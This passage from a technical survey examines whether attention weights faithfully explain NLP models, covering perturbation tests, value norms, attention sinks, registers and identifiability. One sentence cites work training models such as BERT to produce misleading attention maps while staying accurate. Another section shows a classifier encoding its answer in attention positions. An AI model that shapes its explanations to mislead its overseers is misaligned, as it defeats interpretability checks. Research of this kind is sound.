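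The results on one dataset, which Jain and Wallace call the exception, gave some support to attention maps as explanations. When a discharge summary led the model to predict diabetes, changing the attention weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search could not find very different weights that preserved it. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in such summaries are very strong evidence of diabetes, so a model that stops attending to them no longer predicts it. When the model predicted no diabetes, very different weights that preserved the prediction were easy to find.

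They acknowledged that gradients and leave-one-out are not definitive measures of importance, and that how strongly attention should correlate with them is a matter of judgement. They also acknowledged that the attention layer might never produce the alternative weights by itself, a point that became the centre of the dispute.

### Setting the largest weights to zero

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights identify the important inputs to the attention layer. This is a weaker requirement than identifying important words in the text, because earlier layers may have mixed information from other words into each input. Their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics or predicted the rating of a review. In the main design, the model attends first to the words within each sentence and then to the sentences, and the tests changed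 only the weights on sentences.

To remove an item, they set its weight to zero and scaled up the others so that they again added up to one. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0, 0.75 and 0.25. They compared removing the largest weight with removing another one picked at random. For the version with recurrent encoders, these are the shares of test texts in which the model's answer changed, added up from their results:

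| Dataset | After removing the largest weight | After removing a random weight |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| IMDB | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Amazon | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Yelp | 10.4% | 3.4% |

The largest weight clearly matters more than a random one. The same held when Serrano and Smith measured the change in the model's probabilities, and in the few exceptions the two weights were usually close in size. But they were startled that in 86% to 91% of texts, the model gave the same answer without the sentence it had attended to most, even though a typical text had only ten sentences or fewer. Repetition is probably part of the reason, since several sentences of a question about sport may each reveal the topic.

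They therefore removed groups of items, taking them one after another from the top of a ranking until the answer changed. They ranked the items randomly, by attention weight, by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight, and by that gradient multiplied by the weight. If a ranking is good, the answer should change after few removals.

Attention usually did better than the random ranking and worse than the gradient ranking. In every model that had an encoder, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention outnumbered those where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. In ten of those sixteen models, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals for over half of all texts. The test somewhat favours gradients, because it changes weights and the gradient with respect to a weight estimates the effect of changing it. Even so, if removing a smaller set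 of items is enough to change the answer, the attention ranking did not put the decisive items first, regardless of how that set was found.

Serrano and Smith also built models that attend directly to all the words of a text, often hundreds. When these models used a recurrent encoder, the researchers had to remove a very large share of the words before the answer changed, whichever ranking they used. A list of several hundred necessary words wouldn't help a person much, even if it were accurate.

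The encoder made a large difference here too. With a convolutional encoder, where each word exchanges information only with its closest neighbours, the answers changed much sooner. With no encoder, far fewer removals were enough, and ranking by attention worked about as well as ranking by gradients, or better. But the accuracy of those models fell from 75.5% to 72.3% on Yahoo Answers and from 62.3% to 58.2% on Yelp. In both papers, then, attention weights are a fair guide to which words matter as long as each vector still mostly represents one word.

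### Whether another explanation refutes the first

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. They argued that attention weights can't be swapped out independently, because the network computes them with a component it learned together with everything else. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from that component and chosen new ones separately for each text, and nobody had shown a model that would produce such maps.

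They also argued that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that a second explanation does not make the first one wrong. An average IMDB review in the data has 179 words, and the classifier reduces them to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many combinations of 179 weights lead to the same number.

The strength of this second argument depends on what an explanation is for. If explanations only have to be plausible, there can be any number of them. If they have to report what the model relied on, "waste" and "was" are competing answers, and choosing between them requires evidence other than the map. Wiegreffe and Pinter grant this, and under the stricter definition they accept Jain and Wallace's requirement that there should be no very different alternatives. They set out to test it more fairly on the two-class datasets.

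They first tested whether the models needed attention at all by training the same LSTM with equal weights on every word and comparing its F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) with the original's. The score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, where the model separates business stories from world news. It fell from 0.942 to 0.934 on posts about hockey and baseball, and from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST, which contains single sentences from film reviews. The drops were larger on IMDB (0.902 to 0.879), on telling two kinds of anemia apart (0.938 to 0.899) and on diabetes (0.775 to 0.706). They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", dropped AG News and the hockey and baseball posts, and kept SST as a borderline case.

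This is a fair complaint about the choice of datasets. If a model does as well without learned attention weights, it's unsurprising that they can be shuffled. But a classifier for AG News with an attention layer will still produce a heatmap for every story, and someone reading the heatmap can't tell from it that the model could have done as well without learned weights.

They next trained eight copies of the model from different random starting points, to see how much attention varies when nobody is trying to change it. On SST the maps hardly differed. On discharge summaries for patients without diabetes they differed a lot, probably because no particular word in such a summary signals the absence of diabetes. This makes it less impressive that Jain and Wallace could find very different weights there. It is also a reason to be cautious about reading any one of these maps, since retraining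 the same model could have produced a quite different one.

In the most important experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter made the adversary fairer by training a complete second model for each dataset, instead of choosing weights text by text. They trained it to make the same predictions as the original while attending to different words, with a setting that controlled the balance between the two goals. A real attention layer therefore computed every map from this model.

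On all four remaining datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter's second models matched the original F1 scores almost exactly, while their attention differed from the original by an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.41 to 0.51. When they pushed the attention further from the original, the results varied by dataset. On IMDB the divergence reached 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, and the F1 score was still 0.905. On diabetes a divergence of 0.646 lowered the score to 0.690, below the score with uniform weights. On SST the attention could change almost without limit with no further drop in the score. Wiegreffe and Pinter admit that most of these results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. They add that Jain and Wallace's search considerably exaggerated how easy it is, because a single model that has to work for all texts has much less freedom.

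An adversary of this kind shows that a model's predictions do not determine its attention map, which Sarpong and Commey still give as the core of the case against attention. The original map could still be faithful to its own network, and so could the adversary's, because the two are different networks and may reach the same answers in different ways. Testing whether the original map is faithful still requires experiments on the original model.

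### Lending the weights to a simpler model

In their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the learned weights are useful outside the network that produced them. They built a simple classifier that processes each word without information from the others, and imposed external attention weights on it during both training and testing. If the LSTM's weights pick out informative words, they should improve the simple model's performance, and the adversary's weights should improve it just as much if they are an equally good explanation.

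These are the F1 scores. The last column is the score of the adversary itself, the second LSTM, which produced the weights used in the column before it.

| Dataset | Simple model, uniform weights | Simple model, weights it learned itself | Simple model, original LSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights | Adversary itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 | 0.690 |
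| Anemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 | 0.938 |
| SST | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 | 0.815 |
| IMDB | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 | 0.905 |

On every dataset, the original LSTM's weights helped the simple model more than the weights it learned itself, so they are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights were much worse than the original's on three datasets, and on SST and IMDB they were worse than no weighting. On the anemia dataset, the adversary's weights did as well as the original's. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the data, which contain mostly one kind of anemia and a few indicative words that are hard for an adversary to avoid. The adversary's attention also stayed closer to the original on this dataset (a divergence of 0.58, against more than 0.61 on the others).

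They took these results as evidence that the adversary had lost some understanding of the data. The last two columns suggest another reading, that the adversary's weights worked well inside the adversary but not in the simple model. On IMDB the adversary scored 0.905, about as high as the original LSTM, but its weights lowered the simple model's score to 0.700. The adversary's LSTM had probably carried the relevant information to the positions it attends to, which the simple model cannot do.

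If so, the test measures whether the highlighted words are informative when taken one at a time, and the original weights pass. But a network can rely on words that are uninformative alone, or carry information from an informative word to an uninformative one before it attends. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that the weights encode a kind of importance "which is not model-dependent", whereas a faithful explanation has to depend on the model.

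They conclude, more modestly than the title suggests, that attention can serve as a plausible explanation and that their four tests can help people judge it in a particular case. They say that anyone who wants the one faithful account of how a model links its input to its output should take "pause".

### When the yardsticks disagree

Wiegreffe and Pinter had accepted the correlation results, but others soon objected that disagreement with gradients should count against attention only if gradients agree with other attribution methods. *Order in the Court* (2021) and *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), both by Neely, Schouten and colleagues, applied Jain and Wallace's test to five newer methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour on altered copies of a text. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT compare the real input with a blank one. The remaining two were versions of SHAP,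 each built on one of those two methods.

They applied the methods to a bidirectional LSTM with attention and to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. For the LSTM they used the raw attention weights, and for DistilBERT the output of attention rollout. The texts included film reviews and pairs of sentences. In the 2021 results, which leave out the comparisons between each version of SHAP and the method it is built on, the average τ was as follows:

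| Model | Attribution methods with one another | Attribution methods with attention |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DistilBERT | 0.09 | 0.16 |

On the transformer, the five methods agreed with attention rollout slightly better than they agreed among themselves. Even the two versions of SHAP, which are meant to approximate the same quantity, had an average τ of only 0.04 to 0.18 on DistilBERT, depending on the dataset. Low agreement with other methods is therefore a poor reason to reject attention on the transformer, since every other method fails the same test.

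Neely and colleagues give two further reasons to abandon this kind of test. First, τ counts every pair of words, including those that hardly matter. In one of their examples, nearly all the methods highlight the word "technically", and a reader would call the heatmaps similar, yet the average τ is 0.01. Second, the test assumes a single ideal ranking, but when two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other, it isn't obvious which should rank higher.

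The objection is much weaker for the models that Jain and Wallace tested. With a recurrent encoder and single texts, the five other methods agreed with one another far more than with attention. For the LSTM on SST sentences, they agreed with one another at values between 0.44 and 0.97, while attention agreed with them at only 0.11 to 0.14. The results for IMDB reviews were similar. Some of that agreement is between closely related methods, but LIME works differently from the others and still agreed with them at 0.44 to 0.50 on SST. In 2021, Neely and colleagues considered it unlikely that largely unrelated methods would agree only because they share the same errors.

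Their advice is to try several methods and have people check whether the explanations match human intuition in each case, perhaps along with other diagnostic tests. Human intuition can only judge whether an explanation is plausible, so that check would leave open the question Jain and Wallace had asked. Bastings and Filippova instead asked why researchers who judge attention by how well it matches gradients don't simply use the gradients.

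### Tasks that need attention

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, attributed such results to the tasks used. They argue that in a classifier with a single input text and a learned constant in place of the query, the attention layer is only a gate that scales each word up or down according to that word's own vector. In translation, however, the weights depend on what the decoder has produced so far, and in tasks with two texts, the weights on one text depend on the other.

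One study compared ordinary models with models that had uniform attention weights. On four single-text datasets, training and testing with uniform weights lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point on average. Imposing uniform weights only after training lowered it by 3.9 points, because the rest of the network had adapted to the learned weights. In translation the losses were large. On a set of image captions, the BLEU score fell from 31.3 to 20.9 when the model was trained with uniform weights, and to 1.9 when uniform weights were imposed only after training.

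Accuracy fell even further on paired texts. In SNLI, the model has to decide whether one sentence (the premise) implies a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Uniform weights lowered the accuracy from 75.7% to 33.9%, about what guessing among three answers would give. This drop reflects the model's design more than the task. The classifier received only the weighted sum of the premise's vectors. The hypothesis could affect the answer only through the weights, so it had no effect when they were uniform.

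Neely and colleagues' LSTM gave its classifier a summary of both sentences, and it scored 80.7% on SNLI with learned attention weights and 80.4% with uniform ones. A task with two texts therefore doesn't require learned attention weights unless the model is designed with no other way to pass information between the texts.

Vashishth and colleagues also asked annotators whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to the model's prediction. They used 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled ones, from IMDB and from bAbI, a set of artificial questions about short stories. With the original weights, the annotators found the words relevant in 84% of the IMDB examples and 98.5% of the bAbI examples. Shuffling lowered the share of correct predictions from 91% to 84% on IMDB, and from 98% to 24% on bAbI. So on IMDB the maps looked sensible even though the predictions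 hardly depended on them, as we would expect if the maps were plausible but unfaithful explanations.

For bAbI, they conclude that attention does reflect the reasoning behind the answer. The shuffling shows that the model depends on its weights, which is necessary for that conclusion but not sufficient, because scrambling the weights can break a model even if the largest weight is not on the most important word. Removing the largest weight is a more relevant test. Compared with removing a random weight, it changed the output substantially in the paired-text and translation tasks but had little effect with single texts. However, Jain and Wallace's lowest correlation between attention and gradients, −0.02, comes from a bAbI task, and their SNLI models reached only 0.31 to 0.33, so a model that needs its attention weights can still have weights that disagree with the gradients.

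### What carries over to transformers

The 2019 experiments changed the only attention layer in a small classifier, or the last of two. Serrano and Smith warned that models with several heads, or with self-attention, might behave differently. Two of the other studies contain evidence on that. Neely and colleagues repeated the uniform-weight comparison on both of their models, with these test accuracies:

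| Dataset | LSTM, learned | LSTM, uniform | DistilBERT, learned | DistilBERT, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 66.7% | 65.9% | 77.9% | 59.9% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 80.7% | 80.4% | 87.1% | 77.0% |
| Quora (question pairs) | 83.0% | 82.9% | 88.8% | 83.2% |
| SST (single sentences) | 82.6% | 82.3% | 84.2% | 82.3% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 87.2% | 87.4% | 89.0% | 87.9% |

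With uniform attention weights, the transformer lost up to 18 points on sentence-pair tasks, where the LSTM lost less than one. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that the model does not need its attention is therefore much weaker for transformers on these tasks. On film-review sentiment, DistilBERT, like the LSTM, did almost as well with uniform weights. Much of the dispute was about datasets on which attention helps neither architecture much.

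Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in BERT and in a translation transformer, layer by layer. Performance fell substantially on all kinds of tasks, including those with a single input text. They say this is because self-attention always compares a token with other tokens, so it never reduces to a simple gate. In the translation model, performance fell most when they shuffled the first decoder layer or the attention from decoder to encoder, which almost completely stopped information from reaching the translation.

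A transformer's attention weights therefore matter to its output, but older results suggest that they may be unreliable as importance scores for words. In recurrent models, attention was a poor guide to importance because the encoder had already mixed information between words. It improved when Jain and Wallace or Serrano and Smith removed that mixing, but every layer of a transformer mixes tokens. Jain and Wallace also got comparable results with the scaled dot product that transformers use to compute attention scores, so the older scoring formula is not the cause. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* trained several models, including BERT, to stay accurate while producing misleading attention maps.

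Interventions on attention weights are harder to interpret in a deep network. Jain and Wallace could change the weights without changing any of the vectors being summed. In a transformer, changing a weight in the third layer changes the vectors that reach the fourth, and with them the queries, keys and attention maps of all later layers. Bastings and Filippova report a related philosophical objection from Grimsley and colleagues, who argue that attention cannot be a causal explanation at all because nobody can intervene on it and leave everything else unchanged. That seems too strong for a single attention layer at the end of a network, since everything before it stays the same, but it is a real difficulty for a transformer. An experimenter has to decide whether to let the later maps respond or hold them fixed, and the two experiments measure different things.

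Recent papers have adopted the methods of 2019 more readily than the conclusions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* says the dispute helped move research from looking at attention maps to intervening on heads. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) extends the tests to models that generate text, including GPT-2 and two versions of LLaMA 3.2. It first checks that an intervention moves attention (between 16% and 24% of the total weight), then tests whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. The first check is a sensible addition because an unchanged answer means little if the attention barely moved.

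Other papers use the tests to defend a particular model. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), on predicting which laws apply to a court case, repeats the argument that attention is one explanation among several. It then deletes the sentences with the most attention and checks how the predictions change. Deleting a sentence also removes its contribution to the vectors of other sentences, so this test comes closer than zeroing a weight to what a lawyer reading the map would want to know.

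*CVTA* (2026), a model that forecasts irregular time series, follows Serrano and Smith more closely. It sets the weights of the most attended variables to zero, rescales the rest and measures the forecasting error on the same targets before and after. The error rose substantially and consistently, and the paper concludes that the weights are faithful. The result is good evidence that the model uses those variables. Showing that the weights also rank the variables correctly would require testing whether another ranking finds a smaller set of variables whose removal raises the error as much, a comparison on which attention did badly in 2019.

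## Why a large attention weight can carry little information

A token's contribution to a head's output is its attention weight multiplied by its transformed value vector, W_O W_V xⱼ. The attention map shows only the weight, which does not determine the contribution by itself.

Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on one token and 0.1 on another, and their transformed value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 5. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the second one of length 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The first token looks nine times as important on the attention map, although the second contributes more than five times as much.

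### Weight times value

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, checked how often this happens in BERT, using the same 992 Wikipedia passages as Clark and colleagues. The standard deviation of the transformed values' lengths was 22% of their mean, averaged over the heads. In the head where the lengths varied most, the longest was 13 times as long as the shortest.

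A 22% spread in length would rarely change a ranking by weight, because the weights differ by much more. But for some tokens the lengths systematically offset the weights. The more weight a head put on BERT's separator, the shorter the separator's transformed value tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). The correlation was −0.34 for the marker that opens the text, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. When Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied weight by length, they found that the separator contributed little, even in the layers where it receives over half of the attention. This explains why changing the attention to the separator barely affects BERT's output. It also supports Clark and colleagues' suspicion that heads attend to the separator when their usual function doesn't apply.

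BERT also plays down common words by shortening their transformed value vectors, which an attention map cannot show. Rare words had longer vectors than common ones (a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector's length), while frequency was almost unrelated to the attention weights (0.06). In a German-to-English transformer, multiplying each weight by the vector's length gave more accurate word alignments than using the weights alone. Part of the transformer's poor result in Ding and colleagues' comparison may therefore come from ignoring vector length.

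A vector's length still doesn't tell us its direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, and the rest of the network may not use a particular direction. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) studies a model small enough to calculate the effect of direction exactly. The model has one attention layer and a linear output layer, and it classifies a text as positive if the output is above zero. With a single head, the output is Σₜ αₜ(w·vₜ), where αₜ is the weight on token t, vₜ is its value and w holds the coefficients of the output layer. Each token's contribution αₜ(w·vₜ) can be positive or negative, but αₜ is always positive, so the attention map can't distinguish evidence for the answer from evidence against it. In one of the paper's examples, LIME and gradient × input both mark the word "questionable" as negative, while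 attention ranks "popular" highest, which none of the other methods do.

They then derived formulas for two other explanations of the same model. The gradient of the output with respect to token t's vector is

αₜ W_Vᵀw + (αₜ/√d)(w·vₜ − w·Σₛ αₛvₛ) W_Kᵀq

where q is the query of the classification token, whose row of the map produces the answer, and d is the number of entries in q. The first term is the effect of changing the token's value. The second is the effect of changing its key, and with it where the head attends. Both terms are proportional to αₜ, so in a model this shallow we should expect gradients and attention to agree to some extent. But both also depend on the output layer.

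To make its altered copies of a text, LIME replaces random words with a placeholder. Lopardo and colleagues proved that for long texts without repeated words, the LIME score of token t is roughly proportional to w·(αₜvₜ − α′ₜv′ₜ), where α′ₜ and v′ₜ are the weight and value of the placeholder at the same position. LIME therefore compares the word's contribution with the placeholder's, and a different placeholder can change the score. (The reference for such comparisons is one of the choices that Sarpong and Commey want every attribution study to report.)

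Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME offer more insight than the attention map because they account for the values and the output layer. They add that when w·vₜ = 0, αₜ has no influence, whatever its size. This holds for the token's own contribution to the output, but the token can still affect the output by taking weight away from others. If such a token has a weight of 0.9, and the only other token has a weight of 0.1 and w·v = 5, the output is 0.5. Deleting the first token gives the second all the weight and raises the output to 5. The theorem about LIME doesn't cover this case because its assumptions prevent any token from keeping a large share of the weight as the text grows.

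### Attention sinks in language models

In large language models, such tokens receive much of the attention. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named them attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted a model to read endless text while storing the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. Llama-2-13B failed when it stored only the last 1,024 tokens of a long book, with a perplexity of 5,158. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 5 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.) Storing the first four tokens of the book and the last 1,020 lowered the perplexity to 5.40. Replacing the original first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the content of those tokens hardly mattered.

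Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to one even when no token holds relevant information. The surplus weight tends to go to the first tokens because every later token can attend to them. If a sink holds 80% of a head's weight, deleting it multiplies all the other weights by five, and the head adds far more to the residual stream than it did in training.

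Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the marker at the start of a typical prompt. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's vector in the residual stream is unusually long, but its keys and values are unusually short. The token still gets high attention scores because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries. Its large weight therefore multiplies a short value vector, as with BERT's separator.

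Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. In their example, the start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. So when the head puts a large weight on the start marker, it adds almost nothing to the current token. A reader who takes the attention map as a list of influences would wrongly conclude that the start marker has a large effect.

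Barbero and colleagues argue that training produces so many idle heads because they keep the model from mixing its tokens too much. Every attention layer blends information from different tokens, and in a deep model with a long input, repeated blending would otherwise make the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart. When they changed a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change affected the other tokens' vectors much more if they had removed the start marker. This test alone is not conclusive, because removing the marker may also make the prompt unfamiliar to the model. But their theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and they confirmed both predictions.

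Sinks seem to form differently in different models. In Llama-2, according to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), the first token's vector suddenly becomes much longer in the same early layer where the sink appears. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies the components that produce the sink in GPT-2, and finds that each can be absent from other models that still have sinks.

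Leaving the first token out of an attention map doesn't remove every sink, because sinks also occur elsewhere. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examines 11 model families and finds weaker sinks that arise mostly in the middle layers and last for a varying number of layers. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) finds sinks on language tags and punctuation in the translation model NLLB-200, regardless of their position. In diffusion language models, which generate text by repeatedly refining a whole masked text, sinks move or vanish between steps. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that masking the strongest sinks in these models causes only minor losses.

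### Models without sinks

Xiao and colleagues added 1 to the denominator of the softmax in a small model, which lets a head's weights sum to less than one. This might remove sinks if they exist because weights have to add up to one, but the model still relied on its first tokens. Its perplexity was 19.90 when they stored only one of those tokens and 18.01 when they stored four. In another small model, they put the same learned token at the start of every training text, which gave the sink a known place but didn't remove it. Storing that token alone was enough for a perplexity of 18.01.

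Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, removed the attention sink with a gate. After a head has computed its weighted sum, the model multiplies the result by numbers between 0 and 1 calculated from the receiving token's own vector. When a head has nothing to add, numbers near 0 can suppress its output, so it no longer has to put its attention on a sink. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in their example layer it fell from 83% to 4%. In models with 15 billion parameters, the gate also improved perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76, a larger gain than from adding at least as many parameters elsewhere.

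The gate removes one distortion from the attention map but adds a factor that the map leaves out. Each row of weights still adds up to one, so a head with an almost closed gate can produce a sharp, sensible-looking map while adding almost nothing to the output. Qiu and colleagues found that many gate values are close to zero, so this is probably common. A token's contribution in such a model depends on the weight, the value and the gate together.

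### Bright patches in the background of images

Vision transformers have a similar problem. DINO, a model trained on images without labels, became known for attention maps that outline the main object. In the maps of its successor, DINOv2, and several other vision transformers, a few isolated patches stand out, often in plain background. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that these patches have output vectors about ten times as long as those of other patches. In the largest DINOv2 model, they make up 2.4% of patches and appear from around layer 15 of 40. They appear only after a third of training and only in the three largest of the six model sizes.

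Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers to find out what these vectors contain. The classifiers identified a patch's position in the image more accurately from an ordinary patch (41.7%) than from an outlier (22.8%). But when they classified the type of aircraft in a photograph from a single patch vector, their accuracy was 17.1% with an ordinary patch and 79.1% with an outlier. Darcet and colleagues interpret these results to mean that the model finds patches that closely resemble their neighbours, discards the local content and uses the space to store information about the whole image.

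These patches therefore contain information, unlike the sinks of language models. A large weight on a patch of sky may carry a lot of information about the aircraft, but the heatmap wrongly shows the sky as the source of that information.

The remedy is to add a few learned tokens, called registers, that belong to no part of the image and that the model discards at the end. Adding even one register made the bright patches disappear. With four, a method that locates objects from DINOv2's features improved from 35.3% to 55.4% on a standard set of photographs, though the same method did slightly worse with another model, OpenCLIP (38.8% to 37.1%). *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the long vectors to particular neurons and removes them from already trained models by editing those neurons' activity.

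The maps are more plausible because they are cleaner and outline objects better, but it is less clear whether they are also more faithful. The registers have presumably taken over storing information about the whole image, and a heatmap leaves out the attention weight on them because they have no position in the image.

Sinks also affect models that answer questions about images. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) compares ten such models at the layer where the effect is strongest. In seven, a few patches receive between a quarter and four fifths of the attention given to the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four patches per image receive 66%. In the other three models, the share is at most 12%. Which group a model belongs to depends largely on the language model inside it, so a bright spot on an attention map may reflect the language model more than the photograph.

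### Different maps with the same output

Even if every value vector had the same length, the attention map would still contain detail that has no effect on the output. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) proves this for any head whose input has enough tokens.

A receiving token has a row of n attention weights, a = (a₁, …, aₙ). If the n transformed values are the rows of a matrix T, the head's output is aT. Another row a + u gives the same output if uT = 0. Each value vector has d numbers, so T has at most d independent columns, and uT = 0 amounts to at most d equations. The new weights must also add up to one, which adds the equation u₁ + … + uₙ = 0. That makes at most d + 1 equations for n unknowns, so if n is greater than d + 1, the solutions form a space of at least n − d − 1 dimensions. For a text of 512 tokens and BERT's value vectors of 64 numbers, the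 space has at least 512 − 64 − 1 = 447 dimensions. For Qiu and colleagues' models, with 4,096 tokens and value vectors of 128 numbers, it has at least 3,967.

The new weights must also be nonnegative. Softmax makes every weight positive, so any solution u works if we shrink it enough. But when a head puts almost all its weight on one token, the other weights are so close to zero that many solutions allow only tiny changes.

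Different attention weights can produce the same output. For example, if three tokens have the values 1, −1 and 0, the weights 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 give an output of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The largest weight moves from the token with value 0 to the token with value 1, but the output stays the same.

Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that T cancels and looking at the rest, which they call effective attention. Both maps in the example reduce to 0.15, −0.15 and 0. In BERT, effective and ordinary attention are identical for texts of up to 64 tokens and become less similar as texts get longer than that. The peak on the separator in the middle layers disappears in effective attention.

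Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, repeated the comparison between ordinary and effective attention on five language tasks. On one task, deciding whether one text follows from another, vertical stripes dominated 27.9% of BERT's ordinary attention maps, which means that most tokens attended to the same few tokens. With effective attention, the share fell to 11.5%. The separator and punctuation became less prominent on most tasks, but the marker that opens the text did not. Kobayashi and colleagues, by contrast, had found that this marker also contributed little.

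The two methods correct different problems, which may explain the disagreement. Effective attention removes only the part of the attention weights that cancels exactly in the output, so a token with a very short value vector can keep its full weight. In the example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, effective attention would leave both weights unchanged (unless the two value vectors lie along the same line), so the ranking would still be wrong. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector corrects that ranking but misses cancellation between tokens.

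Negative weights are hard to read as shares of attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) proposes a variant whose weights always add up to one but can be negative, contrary to the paper's claim. For three tokens with values of 1, −1 and 0 and original weights of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, the method gives new weights of −0.09, 0.76 and 0.33. The third token gets a third of the attention even though its value is zero.

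A more serious objection to Brunner and colleagues' result is that the head might not be able to produce the alternative weights. It computes its scores from queries and keys. If these have 64 numbers each, the table of scores has a rank of at most 64, so every row is a combination of the same 64 or fewer rows. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) tested this on film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*. For each review, they constructed 1,000 random alternatives that satisfied Brunner and colleagues' conditions, and none could have come from a head with keys of 64 numbers.

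Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are "more identifiable" than people had thought, but still not unique. I think a simple count supports their conclusion that the weights are not unique. For 512 tokens, rank-64 score tables can vary in 64 × (1,024 − 64) = 61,440 independent ways, while keeping the head's output the same for every token imposes only 512 × 64 = 32,768 conditions. So random alternatives fail because most tables have too high a rank for the head to produce, but a head with other query and key matrices could usually still produce a different map with the same output.

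The trained head still computes only one map for each input, but a large weight in that map may have no effect.

### Weights that work as a code

The pattern of attention weights can itself carry information, in addition to the values that the weights scale. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example in which a classifier attends to the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one. The later layers could then classify the text from the position of the weight alone, regardless of which word was there.

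They built a film-review classifier to see whether training produces such codes. The query summarised the whole review, but attention could only go to the first five tokens and to four meaningless tokens, A, B, C and D, added to every review. If attention marks important words, these four should get very little. In a model that simply added up the weighted vectors, 68.0% of the attention in positive reviews went to A. In negative reviews, 93.5% went to the four added tokens, almost all of it to B, C and D. The model had processed the review while computing the query and then used the added tokens to pass on its classification. The choice of tokens was probably not random, because the word vector of A is slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", and the other three are closer to "bad".

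This map gives no information about which words made the review positive, because the model had used them before the attention layer. A test that sets the largest weight to zero might well support the map anyway, because the model depends on A, and removing A from a positive review would probably change the answer.

The experiment's design encourages this behaviour because, apart from five words, the review could affect the answer only through the weights. The hypothesis was similarly restricted in Vashishth and colleagues' model for sentence pairs. A transformer can also pass such information through its values and residual stream, so it depends less on a code in the weights. The result shows that training can produce such a code, but not how often it does so in transformers.

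Bai and colleagues largely prevented this with two methods. In the first, they trained the rest of the network with random attention weights, so that it couldn't learn to read anything from the pattern, then froze it and trained only the attention. This lowered the share of attention on the four meaningless tokens to 6.9% in positive reviews and 20.6% in negative ones. In the second, they gave more influence in training to examples whose label was hard to guess from the attention weights alone, which lowered the shares to 6.5% and 6.7%.

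## Following influence through many layers

Beyond the first layer, attention weights apply to vectors that already mix information from several words, and the mixing increases with depth.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a small transformer (6 layers with 8 heads each) to read the start of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predict whether the next verb is singular or plural, which it did with 96% accuracy. The task is convenient because we know which word should matter, here "key". Attention patterns differed across positions in the first couple of layers, but the weights were almost uniform in the higher layers. Abnar and Zuidema suggest that the vectors at all positions may carry similar information by then, so it hardly matters which ones a head attends to. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* also describes deeper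 layers as the hardest to interpret.

### Work outside the attention maps

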